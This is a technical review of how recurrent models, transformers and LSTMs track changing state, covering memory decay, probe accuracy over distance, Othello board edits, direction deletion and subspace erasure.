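The comparison covered a transformer and two versions of DeltaNet, each with about 280 million parameters. One DeltaNet had memory factors in the usual range, from 0 to 1, and the other had the wider range, from −1 to 1, that makes swaps possible.

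All three models trained on the same kind of traces, which had five variables and commands that could rearrange all of them at once. Training began with traces of eight commands and a print after every one, and ended with 64 commands and a print after every eight. On test traces with 128 commands and a print after every 16, only the DeltaNet with the wider range reliably gave the right values, averaged over five training runs. The transformer didn't learn to track the variables.

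This is evidence against a simple division between recurrent models and transformers, because both DeltaNets carry a fixed-size memory from token to token but only one could update it as the task requires. The experiment didn't include Mamba, whose usual range of factors is closer to that of the DeltaNet that failed.

A separate test varied how often the state appeared in the text. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a pretrained transformer, on traces of 64 commands with a print after every one to four commands. When each command only swapped two variables, accuracy dropped quickly as prints became rarer. When commands could rearrange all five variables, the model didn't learn the task. Rarer prints give the model fewer examples of the state to learn from and more commands to combine between prints. The experiment changes both at once, so it can't show which hurts the transformer more.

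In the successful DeltaNet, most of the tracking seems to depend on one head, the third in layer 12 of 18. It was the only head in the network that consistently set $\beta$, the strength of DeltaNet's update, to about 2, the value needed for a swap. Restricting this head to the narrower range sharply reduced accuracy, while restricting any other single head in layer 12 had no effect.

A single update can swap only two entries, but rearranging five values takes at most four swaps and each command is several tokens long, so the head could spread the work of one command over its tokens. If it does, it updates the arrangement continually, even through long stretches with no print, as incremental tracking predicts. But the study didn't train a probe on the head's memory, so nobody knows whether each variable's value is linearly readable there, or whether it reaches the residual stream between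 prints.

All of this assumes the text states exactly what changed. Real programs and ordinary stories often don't. For example, a command might swap two variables only if a random number is below one half. The model then needs a probability for each possible arrangement, and a linear memory has trouble updating these probabilities.

Suppose such a command may have swapped the values 2 and 3, and a print then shows that 2 is still in its original place. By elimination, 3 must be in its original place too. A linear update can set the entry for 2 back to 1, because the print shows that value directly, but the entry for 3 stays at 0.5. If the same two steps repeat, the entry for 3 falls to 0.25, then 0.125, and is about 0.001 after ten rounds.

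The model's output step can correct for this by rescaling the entries, as long as they haven't become too small for the computer to represent accurately. A linear probe doesn't rescale its input, so one trained on the early part of such a trace might miss values later in the trace that the model can still recover.

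## How state tracking changes with distance

Suppose a text contains the sentence "The key is in Box 1" and, later, a question about where the key is. Three kinds of distance can make the question harder. Many tokens may separate the sentence from the question, even if the key never moves. The key may move from box to box many times, with the last move just before the question. The whole text may also be longer than any in the model's training data, even if the key first appears one sentence before the question.

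The number of tokens and the number of state updates often grow together. In a parity string, for example, every digit is an update, so a longer string adds both at the same rate. If the string is also longer than those in training, a drop in accuracy could come from fading memory, accumulated errors or unfamiliar positions.

### How a linear memory fades

Each token adds a term to Mamba's recurrent state, and every later token multiplies that term by its own decay factor. If the factor is always $a$, a fact written with a weight of 1 has a weight of $a^n$ after $n$ more tokens.

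| Decay factor | After 20 tokens | After 100 tokens | After 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.006 | less than $10^{-22}$ |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

In a trained Mamba, the factor varies from token to token. Each one is $\exp(\Delta_t A)$, with $A$ negative, so the product over many tokens is

$$w = \exp\Big(A \sum_t \Delta_t\Big)$$

The weight therefore depends on the sum of the step sizes, not directly on the number of tokens. A fact can survive a long irrelevant passage but be lost at a single token given too large a step size. With $A = -1$, a hundred filler tokens with a step size of 0.001 each leave a weight of 0.90, but one token with a step size of 3 then cuts it to 0.045.

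*SEMA* (2025) argues that the product must tend to zero because every factor lies between 0 and 1. This holds if the factors stay below some fixed number less than 1, but the product may not get close to zero within a text of limited length. With factors of 0.999, most of the weight remains after several hundred tokens.

A small weight can also cause a probe to misclassify a fact. Suppose that one entry of the memory is 1 if the key is in Box 1, −1 if it is in Box 2 and 0 if it is in neither, and that a probe puts the boundaries between these classes at 0.5 and −0.5. If each step multiplies the entry by 0.95, a value of 1 shrinks to 0.36 after 20 steps, and the probe outputs "neither". A probe trained on facts of that age could still recover the key's location, unless later writes to the same entry have obscured it.

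### Why attention can lose a fact

Attention has no built-in decay with distance. A transformer can give a token from 1,000 positions ago as much weight as the previous one if their keys match the query equally well. But the weights sum to one, so any weight on other tokens leaves less for the distant token.

If the right token's score is higher than all the others by $s$, and there are $n$ tokens in total, its weight is

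$$\frac{e^s}{e^s + n - 1}$$

With $s = 5$, the right token gets 60% of the attention weight among 100 tokens but only 13% among 1,000. With $s = 10$, it still gets 96% among 1,000. *SEMA* contrasts this dilution with Mamba, whose weights don't have to sum to one and don't disperse in the same way.

Tokens that match equally well cause a different problem. If the key has been in four boxes, four sentences mention it, and the model has to use the latest one. This requires information about order, which may be unreliable at positions beyond those in training.

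*Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (2025) compared how strongly each token influences the last one in Mamba and in Pythia. In Pythia, tokens at the beginning and end had more influence than those in the middle. In Mamba, the nearest tokens had the most influence, and influence fell off with distance exponentially faster than in Pythia.

These are influence scores, not probe accuracies. The next word usually depends on nearby words, so a model could hold an old fact that has almost no influence until someone asks about it. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) notes that such studies show when Mamba forgets, but not what it forgets.

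### Probe accuracy in longer contexts

Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Contextual Representation Flow in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, come closer to measuring readability over distance. They trained linear probes on frozen transformers and Mamba models, all pretrained on the same text. In one task, the model received a list of random key-value pairs and had to return the value of one key. In the other, it received several documents and a question that one of them answered. The probe had to identify the relevant pair or document from the vector at the final token.

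The table gives probe accuracy in percent, averaged over the two tasks. The first figure is for the best layer, and the figure in brackets is for the last layer. The best-layer figures are calculated from the reported drop between the two layers.

| Model | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-2.7B (transformer) | 99.6 (88.7) | 89.4 (70.7) | 78.4 (53.1) | not tested |
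| Pythia-2.8B (transformer) | 99.7 (95.9) | 86.3 (72.3) | 76.3 (60.9) | not tested |
| Mamba-2.8B | 99.4 (93.0) | 74.2 (62.5) | 55.7 (41.7) | 48.9 (36.7) |
| Mamba2-2.7B | 99.5 (86.0) | 74.8 (57.2) | 58.8 (38.2) | 43.0 (29.7) |

The best layers of all four models are almost equally readable at 300 tokens, but the transformers are about 20 percentage points ahead at 2,000 tokens. The paper's text gives smaller drops for the Mamba models than its table does. Using the text's figures would put the Mamba models' best layers slightly lower and widen the gap.

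The horizontal axis is the total length of the context, not the distance back to the answer. A longer list has more pairs, which gives the probe more classes and makes guessing harder. This affects every model, so the gap between the two architectures at a given length is more informative than the decline of any one model. The facts never change, so the experiment can't show what happens after many updates.

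Hoang and colleagues attribute the decline to limited capacity. But the probe reads only the final token, which comes after the question, so a low score could mean either that Mamba's recurrent state lost the answer or that the state kept it but the model didn't carry it into the final token's vector. At 2,000 tokens, GPT-Neo's last-layer accuracy was 25 points below its best, so probing only the last layer can also understate what a transformer encodes.

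In GPT-Neo, the vectors of different tokens within a layer had an average similarity of around 90% through most of the network. In Mamba-2.8B, the average stayed around 10% until about layer 40 of 64 and then rose to 70%. GPT-Neo's probe accuracy peaked around layer 10 of 32, even though similarity was high there. A large component that all tokens share raises their similarity without removing the differences that a probe uses.

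### When Mamba fails to store the right fact

Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, tested the capacity explanation by putting the question first. Their prompts named a person, gave a phonebook, and then asked for that person's ten-digit number, so the model could in principle ignore every other entry and remember only ten digits. Memory size shouldn't be the main limit, since each layer of the larger Mamba-2 model they tested has 1,048,576 numbers of recurrent state, while a phonebook with 150 entries contains 1,500 digits.

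*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* had already found that Mamba did worse than transformers even when the question came first. Yarden and colleagues changed one thing, adding the word "target" before the right entry. This more than doubled the task accuracy of the larger, 8-billion-parameter model on long phonebooks. Accuracy still fell as the phonebook grew, but much less steeply.

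To find out where the failure happened, they replaced the phone numbers with 20 possible professions and trained linear probes on the recurrent state at entries after the target. The target's profession was easier to read, and from earlier layers, when the target's entry had the extra word. Without that word, Mamba apparently stored the profession less well from the start.

This happens because of how Mamba sets its gates. At each layer, the step size $\Delta_t$ depends on the current token's vector. A layer can store the right digits only if that vector encodes the match between the entry and a name from hundreds of tokens earlier. Yarden and colleagues trained more probes to distinguish the target entry from the others. The probes could do this after one or two layers with the extra word, but without it their accuracy levelled off only after nearly ten. In both cases, the gates lagged behind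 the token vectors and took roughly ten layers to reflect the distinction fully.

Yarden and colleagues then copied the gate values for the ten digits from a run with the extra word into a run without it. Accuracy rose almost to the first run's level, and copying in the other direction lowered it by a similar amount. Most of the gain came from the early and middle layers, including some where the token's vector already encoded that the entry was relevant but the gates didn't yet reflect it. Increasing the gate values for the correct digits raised accuracy to nearly 100%.

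This is strong evidence that gates contribute to the failure in these two Mamba-2 models, though the decline that remained with the extra word suggests they aren't the only cause. A transformer can avoid the problem by comparing the name with every entry at the end.

The same problem should matter less in Othello, where every move changes the board and few tokens can safely be ignored. It could matter more in a long story that mentions the key once among hundreds of other objects. But the phonebook task doesn't test updates, and Yarden and colleagues plotted their probe results against layer rather than the number of entries since the target.

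Wang and Reid followed individual concepts from token to token in Mamba-2. One prompt identified Seattle only through the Space Needle. At block 28, Seattle ranked first in the recurrent state from the end of the landmark's name to the end of the prompt, while its rank in the residual stream varied. In another prompt, the month of May became readable late in the residual stream but never entered the recurrent state's top 100, although the model answered correctly. The first example shows that a concept can stay readable in the recurrent state while its readability in the residual stream varies, but two prompts can't establish how often this happens, and neither involves an entity that changes.

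### Four kinds of update

The number of updates matters only if the answer depends on them. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* distinguishes four levels by this dependence, and its benchmark, StateBench, has matched examples of each level.

| Level | Example of an update | What determines the current value |
|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | `let x = 4`, with no later change | the value that x received at the start |
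| aperiodic | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | the latest assignment |
| soluble | `x = x + 5` | the last fresh value and every increment since |
| general finite | `x, y = y, x` | a chain of swaps between variables |

A model can ignore most of the history at the two lower levels, but it has to take account of many earlier updates at the two higher ones. Changing a variable's value could change the final result at a median of 8% of steps for the lower two levels and about 75% for the higher two.

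Converting the swaps in a general finite example into simpler assignments gives all four versions the same number of variables and assignments. In the r-trivial version, each later assignment repeats the variable's initial value, so any mention of the variable gives the right answer, however many assignments come after it.

The researchers trained models with 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on sequences of up to 64,000. The recurrent models were versions of Gated DeltaNet, which adds a decay factor to DeltaNet. Some used the usual range of memory factors, and others used the wider range that permits swaps. Hybrid models combined these recurrent layers with attention. All the results are task accuracies.

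The recurrent models stayed accurate on the first three levels at every length tested, and the hybrids did nearly as well. The transformers learned the first two levels at the training lengths, but one without position inputs got worse as soon as sequences exceeded those lengths. Another, which used rotary position encoding, did not get worse until about ten times the training length.

The r-trivial result is especially useful because no update changes the answer. If a transformer fails there, the cause must be the length itself or the number of competing tokens.

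Gated DeltaNet's update suggests why it can avoid fading:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top$$

Here $S_t$ is a matrix that stores a value $v_t$ under a key $k_t$ of length one. If $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ are both 1, the update replaces the value stored under that key with the new one. Anything stored under a key at right angles to $k_t$ keeps a weight of exactly 1. If the variables' keys are all at right angles to each other, assigning new values to x leaves y unchanged, even after 64,000 assignments. The architecture therefore allows exact storage, but this doesn't show that the trained models use it.

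General finite sequences were harder for every architecture. The transformers didn't fully learn them even at the training lengths. Both versions of Gated DeltaNet did. The version with the usual range deteriorated as soon as sequences exceeded the training length, while the one with the wider range kept working up to about ten times that length. Hybrids with the wider range also generalised further than those without it. Being able to represent swaps therefore helps, but training doesn't reliably produce a solution that works at any length.

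The success of models with the usual range on the soluble level was unexpected, because earlier theory implies that they can't solve some such tasks with exact arithmetic. The paper proves that rounding can overcome this limit in at least one case, by making a repeated update alternate between two memory states. Whether the trained models rely on rounding is unknown.

Models pretrained on ordinary text did much worse. The 7-billion-parameter transformer Olmo 3 and a hybrid of the same size both did well on the lowest level. They reached about 90% on aperiodic examples, though accuracy fell as length increased, and scored at chance on general finite examples of every length. These scores are generous because each is the model's best result from six wordings of the problem.

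Four recent commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, also took a version of the test in which they had to write out the final state instead of choosing from five options. All four did well on the lower two levels. On the higher two, their accuracy fell to chance when the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. This is evidence that long chains of updates remain difficult even for the strongest models. The results can't be used to compare recurrent models with transformers, because the developers don't publish these models' full designs.

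### From 40 tokens to 120

Jiang tested small models on sequences three times as long as those in training. The task accuracies at 120 tokens, averaged over four training runs, were:

| Model | Parity | Permutations of three objects | Bracket depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100.0% | 100.0% | 61.6% |
| Mamba | 77.3% | 48.2% | 52.4% |
| Transformer | 66.6% | 42.1% | 37.4% |

The LSTM does best on all three tasks, followed by Mamba and then the transformer. The LSTM's perfect scores on parity and permutations fit the idea that it maintains a running state with an update that works at any length.

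The transformer may be guessing on parity beyond the training length, even though its 66.6% score is well above the 50% expected from guessing. The models give an answer after every token, and training covered the first 40 positions. If the score averages over all 120 positions, a model that is right on the first 40 and guesses on the other 80 would score $(40 + 80 \times 0.5)/120$, or 66.7%. The same calculation works for permutations. The transformer's probe accuracy after the last layer was about 93% at the training length, which should be close to its task accuracy. Averaging that with one-in-six guesses on the other 80 positions gives 42.0%, almost exactly the reported figure.

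On this reading, the transformer learned nothing about parity or permutations that carried over beyond token 40. Mamba did better than guessing on the last 80 positions, with an implied accuracy of about 66% for parity (guessing gives 50%) and 22% for permutations (guessing gives 17%). It could have tracked parity perfectly until about token 66 and then guessed, or it could have become slightly unreliable right after token 40. An accuracy curve by position would show which happened.

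Replacing learned position vectors with ALiBi or rotary encoding, neither of which needs a learned vector for each position, didn't close the gap on parity and brackets. The learned vectors were an obvious possible cause, because Jiang's main transformer has one for each position and training never used those beyond 40. Enlarging the LSTM and GRU to match the other models' parameter counts didn't change the models' ranking either.

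A transformer could also have learned a method that becomes less precise with length. For example, it might spread its attention evenly over a string of zeros and ones and work out parity from the average. One extra 1 would change the average by 0.025 at token 40 but only by 0.008 at token 120, so the later layers would have to detect much smaller differences than they did in training.

Bracket depth is a less clean test because longer sequences also contain different states. Jiang generated brackets with a 55% chance of opening and a 45% chance of closing, with a maximum depth of 10 and every bracket closed by the end. The deepest levels are rarer in sequences of 40 tokens than in sequences of 120, which have more time to reach them. This could explain some of the LSTM's errors, even if it had no trouble with length itself.

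Jiang also found that the gap between Mamba and the transformer stayed at about 15 points with two, three or four bracket types, and concluded that length, not bracket variety, was the bottleneck. The conclusion is plausible, but this is a weak test of it. Depth doesn't depend on a bracket's type, so adding types makes the task only slightly harder.

These results are all task accuracies. Jiang's layer profiles come from sequences of 40 tokens, so they don't show whether a state became unreadable beyond that length or stayed readable somewhere while the output step failed.

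### The missing curve

A limited search found no study, for any architecture, that plots probe accuracy against the time since a square or entity last changed. Nanda and colleagues report Othello accuracy by layer, and Walker and Lyons plot chess task accuracy against the number of parameters. The nearest matched result is Jiang's probe for the top of the bracket stack when the relevant bracket opened at least eight tokens earlier. Jiang pooled all these distances, so the result does not show how accuracy changes as distance grows.

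Existing Othello models would be enough to start measuring the curve. Each occupied square has an age, the number of moves since its disc last appeared or changed colour, and a count of its colour changes. In the opening C4 C5 D6 E3, the central square D4, which starts out white, has these values:

| Move just played | Colour of D4 | Moves since last change | Changes since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
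| C4 | black | 0 | 1 |
| C5 | black | 1 | 1 |
| D6 | black | 2 | 1 |
| E3 | white | 0 | 2 |

A researcher would train probes on a matched Mamba model and transformer, then report accuracy separately for each combination of disc age and number of changes. Each combination needs its own baseline. For instance, corner discs can't be captured, so old discs include many that were never at risk. Comparing the same square at the same stage of the game would reduce this problem.

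Othello games last at most 60 moves, so text would be better for testing longer distances. A generator could separately vary the number of sentences since the key last moved and the number of times it has moved. Unrelated sentences at the beginning could keep the total length constant and within the training range. A second set of texts could exceed that range while keeping both counts the same.

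If memory decay is Mamba's main problem, probe accuracy on the recurrent state should fall as unrelated sentences accumulate, and fall fastest after tokens with large step sizes. If the main problem is update errors, accuracy should depend more on how often the key has moved. For the transformer, the probe should read the residual stream both before and at the question, in case the model doesn't compute the key's location until then.

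A single probe trained on all distances would test whether the model encodes the fact in the same form at every distance, while separate probes for each distance would test whether the fact is still encoded. If only the separate probes succeed at long distances, the model still encodes the fact, but the scale or direction of the encoding has changed.

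## Whether the models use the state that probes find

To test whether a network uses the board state that a probe decodes, researchers alter the network's activations until the probe decodes a different board, then check whether the predicted moves fit the new board. The best-documented edits of this kind are in Othello transformers.

### Editing an Othello board

Li and colleagues edited 2,000 positions in OthelloGPT, half of which could never arise in legal play. In each position, they chose one square and a new content for it. They then adjusted the vector $x$ at the latest move in small steps:

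$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial L(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the board that the nonlinear probe reads, $B'$ is the target board, $L$ measures the mismatch between them, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. The update works like training a probe, except that it changes the activation and keeps the probe's weights fixed.

Nanda and colleagues used a simpler edit, $x' = x + \alpha w$, where $w$ is the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty".

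Both groups scored the edits the same way. If the altered board allowed $N$ moves, they took the network's top $N$ moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves left out. Each illegal move takes the place of a legal one, so a single mistake adds two to the count.

| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Change one square (Li), reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
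| Change one square (Li), unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's colour (Nanda) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc (Nanda) | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Change a disc's colour after move 30 (Nanda) | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| Undo a capture just made (Nanda) | 1.69 | 0.49 |

An average of 0.12 means that at most 6% of the edited positions had any mistake. The unreachable boards are especially good evidence, because the network can't have memorised which moves are legal on a board that never occurs. The edits after move 30 also matter, because the legal moves can sometimes be read before the full board at that stage of the game, yet the network's predictions still followed the edited board.

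To undo a capture, Nanda and colleagues subtracted the direction for "just flipped" and left the directions for "mine" and "yours" unchanged. This removed about 70% of the errors, while the other edits removed at least 94%. The network may rely mainly on the "mine" and "yours" directions, where the capture would still have been encoded.

Li and colleagues also changed each square in turn and measured the effect on each network's top move. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned some strategy.

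Both groups had to edit several layers to get these results. Li and colleagues got their best results by starting at the fourth layer and repeating the edit at every later one. In one example, they changed the disc on C4 at one layer, and the probe on the next layer found the original disc again. Later layers can restore the true board because they attend to earlier tokens, which the edit does not change. Nanda and colleagues also suggest that information from earlier layers may remain in the residual stream.

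Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time. They took two possible next moves, changed the activation after one move so that the probe decoded the board produced by the other, and compared the network's outputs. The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no apparent effect in the last two layers, even though probe accuracy was close to its peak there.

This makes sense if the network has worked out the legal moves by then, because nothing after the last layer can turn a different board into different legal moves. It also explains why edits failed in the one-layer network, where they were made after the only layer. That failure is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use the board. An edit between the layer's attention and its feed-forward part would be a better test. In a four-layer network with one attention head per layer, edits worked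 about as well as in the eight-layer one.

### How far an edit travels

The main error figures cover only the move right after the edit, so they don't measure whether the false disc would last. In a transformer, it might disappear quickly. If a researcher edits the vector after layer 4 at move 20, layers 1 to 4 at move 21 compute exactly what they would have without the edit. Layers 5 and above can attend to the edited vector, but also to the vectors of 19 earlier tokens, which still fit the true board.

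An edit to a recurrent state reaches every later step. If someone adds $\delta$ to the state of a Mamba layer at token $t$, the state $n$ tokens later differs by

$$A_{t+n} \cdots A_{t+2} A_{t+1}\,\delta$$

Suppose one entry is 1 for a black disc, and the researcher changes it to −1. With a decay factor of 0.99 per move, the original entry would shrink to 0.82 after 20 moves, and the edited one would shrink to −0.82. The edited value fades no faster than the original would have, so it should last until a later move overwrites it. The effect is harder to predict in an LSTM, because the edited memory also changes the gates at the next step.

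Editing Mamba's residual stream would have a different effect, because the layers above would receive the change as one new input and what they had stored from earlier tokens would stay the same. A researcher who wants to plant a lasting false disc should therefore edit the recurrent state, probably in several layers, since more than one may store the disc.

To test whether a model carries the board forward or recomputes it, a researcher could change D5, continue the game with moves that are legal on both the true and the false board, and check the predictions after each move. If Mamba carries the board forward, its predictions should fit the false board until a capture changes D5. If a transformer recomputes the board from the moves, its predictions should soon return to the true board.

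An incomplete search found no experiments that edit the board state inside a Mamba or LSTM game model, though some may exist. The two models in *Exploring Mamba's Capabilities with Chess* would suit such an experiment because they were trained on the same games. The closest experiments on recurrent models restricted one DeltaNet head or copied gate values in Mamba-2, which changed how the model updates its memory but did not write a false state into it.

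Even in a transformer, how well a probe can read a square seems to depend on how long ago the square last changed. Li and colleagues grouped squares by the number of moves since their last change. Nonlinear probes of moderate size did best on squares of intermediate age, which suggests that OthelloGPT takes a little time to register a change and later partly loses it. Few studies measure how readability varies with time since a change, and this one used black and white labels, which suit this network poorly.

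### Deleting one direction

Another common test deletes what the probe found and measures the damage. If $\hat w$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length one, the deletion is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat w)\,\hat w$$

After trying to delete information from a model, researchers often conclude that the model needed it if task accuracy drops sharply, and that it didn't if accuracy stays the same. Jiang objects that both conclusions assume the deletion removed the information.

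In Jiang's example, $h = (y, y)$ stores the same fact twice. For instance, let $y$ represent parity, with a value of 1 when the number of ones so far is odd and −1 when it is even, and suppose the probe reads only the first coordinate.

| | Odd | Even |
|---|---|---|
| Before the deletion | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| After the deletion | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |

The old probe now reads 0 in both cases, so it does no better than chance. A new probe trained on the altered vectors reads the second coordinate and is always right. The model fails if its later layers use the first coordinate and is unaffected if they use the second, but neither result shows what would happen if the vectors no longer encoded $y$.

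The outcome depends on which direction the probe finds. A probe that weighted both coordinates equally would have the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, and deleting that direction would leave (0, 0) whatever the value of $y$. Training a new probe on the altered activations shows whether the information is gone.

In Jiang's models, deleting the direction a probe used almost never stopped a refitted probe from recovering the state. The refitted probe was within 0.02 of its original accuracy in 58 of 60 combinations of task, architecture and training run. For bracket depth in the transformer's first layer, probe accuracy was 1.000 both before the deletion and after refitting. For parity in Mamba's last layer, it was 0.987 before and 0.988 after. On brackets, the models lost close to a third of their task accuracy when one direction was deleted, although the refitted probe was as accurate as before.

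The sizes of these single-direction drops are less certain, because the main text reports at most 4.9% on parity and permutations, while an appendix reports 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer on parity. The objection is based on the refitted probes, so it doesn't depend on which figures are right.

A near-zero drop in accuracy can also mean that the deletion hardly changed the activations. Jiang rescales each coordinate before fitting a probe, and undoing the rescaling gives extra weight to coordinates that barely vary. In the pretrained Mamba-130M, after fine-tuning on parity, the activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one. Deleting that direction lowered task accuracy by 0.02%, which is almost no evidence about whether the model used parity.

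Deleting a probe's direction can do the most harm in a different layer from the one where the probe is most accurate. On brackets, probes on the fine-tuned Mamba-130M peaked at 99.0% after the last layer, where deleting the probe's direction caused a drop of only 0.7%. The largest drop, 46%, came from a deletion four layers earlier. Pythia-160M had a similar pattern, with its largest drop, 30%, also four layers before the last. These drops varied by about 20 percentage points between training runs and don't establish what the models needed. They are consistent with the Othello results, where edits also failed in late layers with accurate probes.

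### Erasing a whole subspace

Jiang's alternative is subspace erasure, which keeps removing directions until no linear probe can read the target. The procedure is called iterative nullspace projection. It comes from earlier work by Ravfogel and colleagues, and Elazar and colleagues had already used it to measure changes in a model's behaviour. The steps are:

1. Train a linear probe for the target at one layer.
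2. Delete the probe's direction from the activations.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and delete its direction too.
4. Continue until a new probe does no better than chance, or until reaching a fixed limit.
5. Run the model with all of those directions deleted at that layer, and measure its task accuracy.
6. Repeat step 5 with the same number of random directions.

The last step is necessary because deleting many directions can damage a model whatever they contain. Jiang measures the damage as

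$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{accuracy after deletion}}{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{chance}}$$

On parity, a fall from 1.00 to 0.60 is a relative drop of 0.8, and a fall to 0.50 is a drop of 1.

The table gives the average relative drop over four runs of the small models, with the drop for random directions in brackets. Deletion was limited to 100 of the 128 directions. For bracket depth, the table gives the results after 32 deletions, because deleting 100 random directions also caused a large drop (0.586 for the transformer).

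| Model | Parity | Permutations | Bracket depth, 32 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.945 (0.001) | 0.968 (0.039) | 0.829 (0.038) |
| Mamba | 0.464 (0.000) | 0.974 (0.010) | 0.564 (0.032) |
| Mamba-2 | 0.972 (0.000) | 0.981 (0.021) | 0.672 (0.010) |
| LSTM | 0.965 (0.000) | 0.925 (0.000) | 0.571 (0.281) |
| GRU | 0.779 (0.024) | 0.853 (0.028) | 0.726 (0.140) |

In every case, deleting the probe's directions did more harm than deleting random ones. Jiang concludes that the models depend on the state that probes can read, although the small drops from deleting single directions had seemed to suggest otherwise.

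This conclusion is well supported for Mamba-2 on parity. After an average of 66 deletions, a new probe scored 0.517, where chance is 0.5, and the model had lost nearly all its accuracy. The support is weaker for the LSTM. After 100 deletions, the model had lost almost all its accuracy, but a new probe could still recover parity 85.9% of the time. By Jiang's standard, the drop in accuracy can't show that the LSTM needed parity, because parity was still recoverable.

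The parity and permutation results also come mostly from the last layer, where those states first become fully readable. Only the output step follows, and it is close to a linear classifier. If no linear probe can read parity from that layer's vector, the output step shouldn't be able to either, so a large drop is nearly guaranteed. The bracket results are more informative because they come from layers with others above them (the first layer in the transformer and the third in Mamba). However, the erasure was incomplete on brackets, since new probes still scored 31–45% after 100 deletions, while position alone gives 24%.

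Mamba on parity is the weak case, with an average drop of 0.46 and a standard deviation of 0.40. In one run, 23 deletions brought a new probe down to 0.514, but the model lost no accuracy. This is strange because little computation is left after the last layer. Parity may have survived in a nonlinear form that the final steps could still use, which linear erasure can't rule out. Jiang doesn't treat the result as a feature of Mamba, since other models varied nearly as much between runs.

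Erasure was also incomplete in the pretrained models, even though Jiang raised the limit to 256 of their 768 directions. Only four of 16 runs reached chance.

| Model and task | Probe accuracy before | Probe accuracy after | Relative drop | Drop for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, parity | 0.981 | 0.538 | 0.713 | 0.024 |
| Mamba-130M, parity | 0.980 | 0.635 | 0.886 | 0.013 |
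| Pythia-160M, brackets | 0.985 | 0.420 | 0.918 | 0.418 |
| Mamba-130M, brackets | 0.987 | 0.492 | 0.713 | 0.103 |

On parity, both models depended on the deleted directions far more than on random ones. The difference between the architectures is not reliable, because the standard deviations were large (0.35 for Pythia and 0.19 for Mamba). On brackets, Pythia had the larger drop, but random deletions also hurt it so much that this doesn't show it depended more on bracket depth.

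### Sufficient is not the same as necessary

Jiang also used activation patching, which copies activations from one sequence to another. The researcher runs the model on two parity strings, one with an odd number of ones up to some position and one with an even number, then copies the vector at that position from the first run into the second. If the second run now gives the first run's answer, the copied vector is sufficient to produce that answer.

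The recovery score compares the model's score for the first answer, before softmax, in three runs:

$$r = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{second}}}{\ell_{\text{first}} - \ell_{\text{second}}}$$

If the score is 4 in the first run, −4 in the second and 3.8 after copying, then copying recovers 7.8 of the 8 points between the two runs, so $r = 7.8/8$, or 97.5%. When Jiang copied the vector after the second-to-last layer of Mamba-130M, recovery averaged 97.5% on parity and 98.4% on brackets.

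The vector at that point therefore almost determines the answer, even when Mamba's last layer carries a recurrent state from the other string. But copying the vector replaces all 768 numbers, so it doesn't isolate parity or bracket depth. The old state also had little opportunity to override the copy, because only one layer was left. Patching an earlier layer would reveal more about where Mamba computes the state.

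A representation can be sufficient to change a model's answer without being necessary for the right one. Suppose a layer holds two copies of a number, $(y, y)$, and the model answers "odd" if their sum is positive. With $y = 1$, the sum is 2. Deleting the first copy leaves a sum of 1, so the answer stays the same and that copy isn't necessary. Changing the first copy to −3 gives a sum of −2, which reverses the answer, so a large enough change to that copy is sufficient.

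The Othello edits are evidence of sufficiency in this sense. They show that the board directions can control the predicted moves, but not that the network would fail without them. Jiang also cites Makelov and colleagues (2024), who found that an edit can change a model's output through a normally inactive pathway. The very low error counts in Othello make this explanation less likely, because the edits had to produce the right set of legal moves on each new board.

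When a model's output is vaguer, it is harder to judge whether the model uses the state that a probe finds. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* studied how a chess transformer represents pinned pieces, which can't move without exposing their own king. Patching along the probe's direction for pins changed the model's evaluation of positions, but two controls, including a "placebo" direction for a broader concept, limited what the study could conclude from that change. Edits to Mamba should have similar controls.

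### Learning new tasks from the same state

A network could use the board to predict moves without relying on it to learn another task. Vafa and colleagues tested this with five architectures, all trained on next-token prediction with the same sequences: a simple recurrent network (RNN), an LSTM, a transformer, Mamba and Mamba-2. The models had the same width but different depths, with 12 layers in the transformer and 24 in each Mamba model, so they weren't fully matched in size.

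One set of sequences came from Othello, and the other from a line of up to five positions, called a lattice. Each token moves a marker one place left or right or leaves it where it is. Starting from position 1, "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2. A model that has learned to organise sequences by position should treat both sequences alike.

The researchers gave each state a random label of 0 or 1 and fine-tuned a model on 100 labelled examples. They then recorded its answers on other sequences and repeated the process with 100 different datasets. One score measures how often the model gives the same answer to two sequences that end in the same state. The other measures how well it separates sequences that end in different states. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both scores need to be high, because a model that gave every sequence the same answer would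 get a perfect same-state score.

| Model | Five-position line: same state | Five-position line: different states | Othello: same state | Othello: different states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.574 | 0.803 | 0.632 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |
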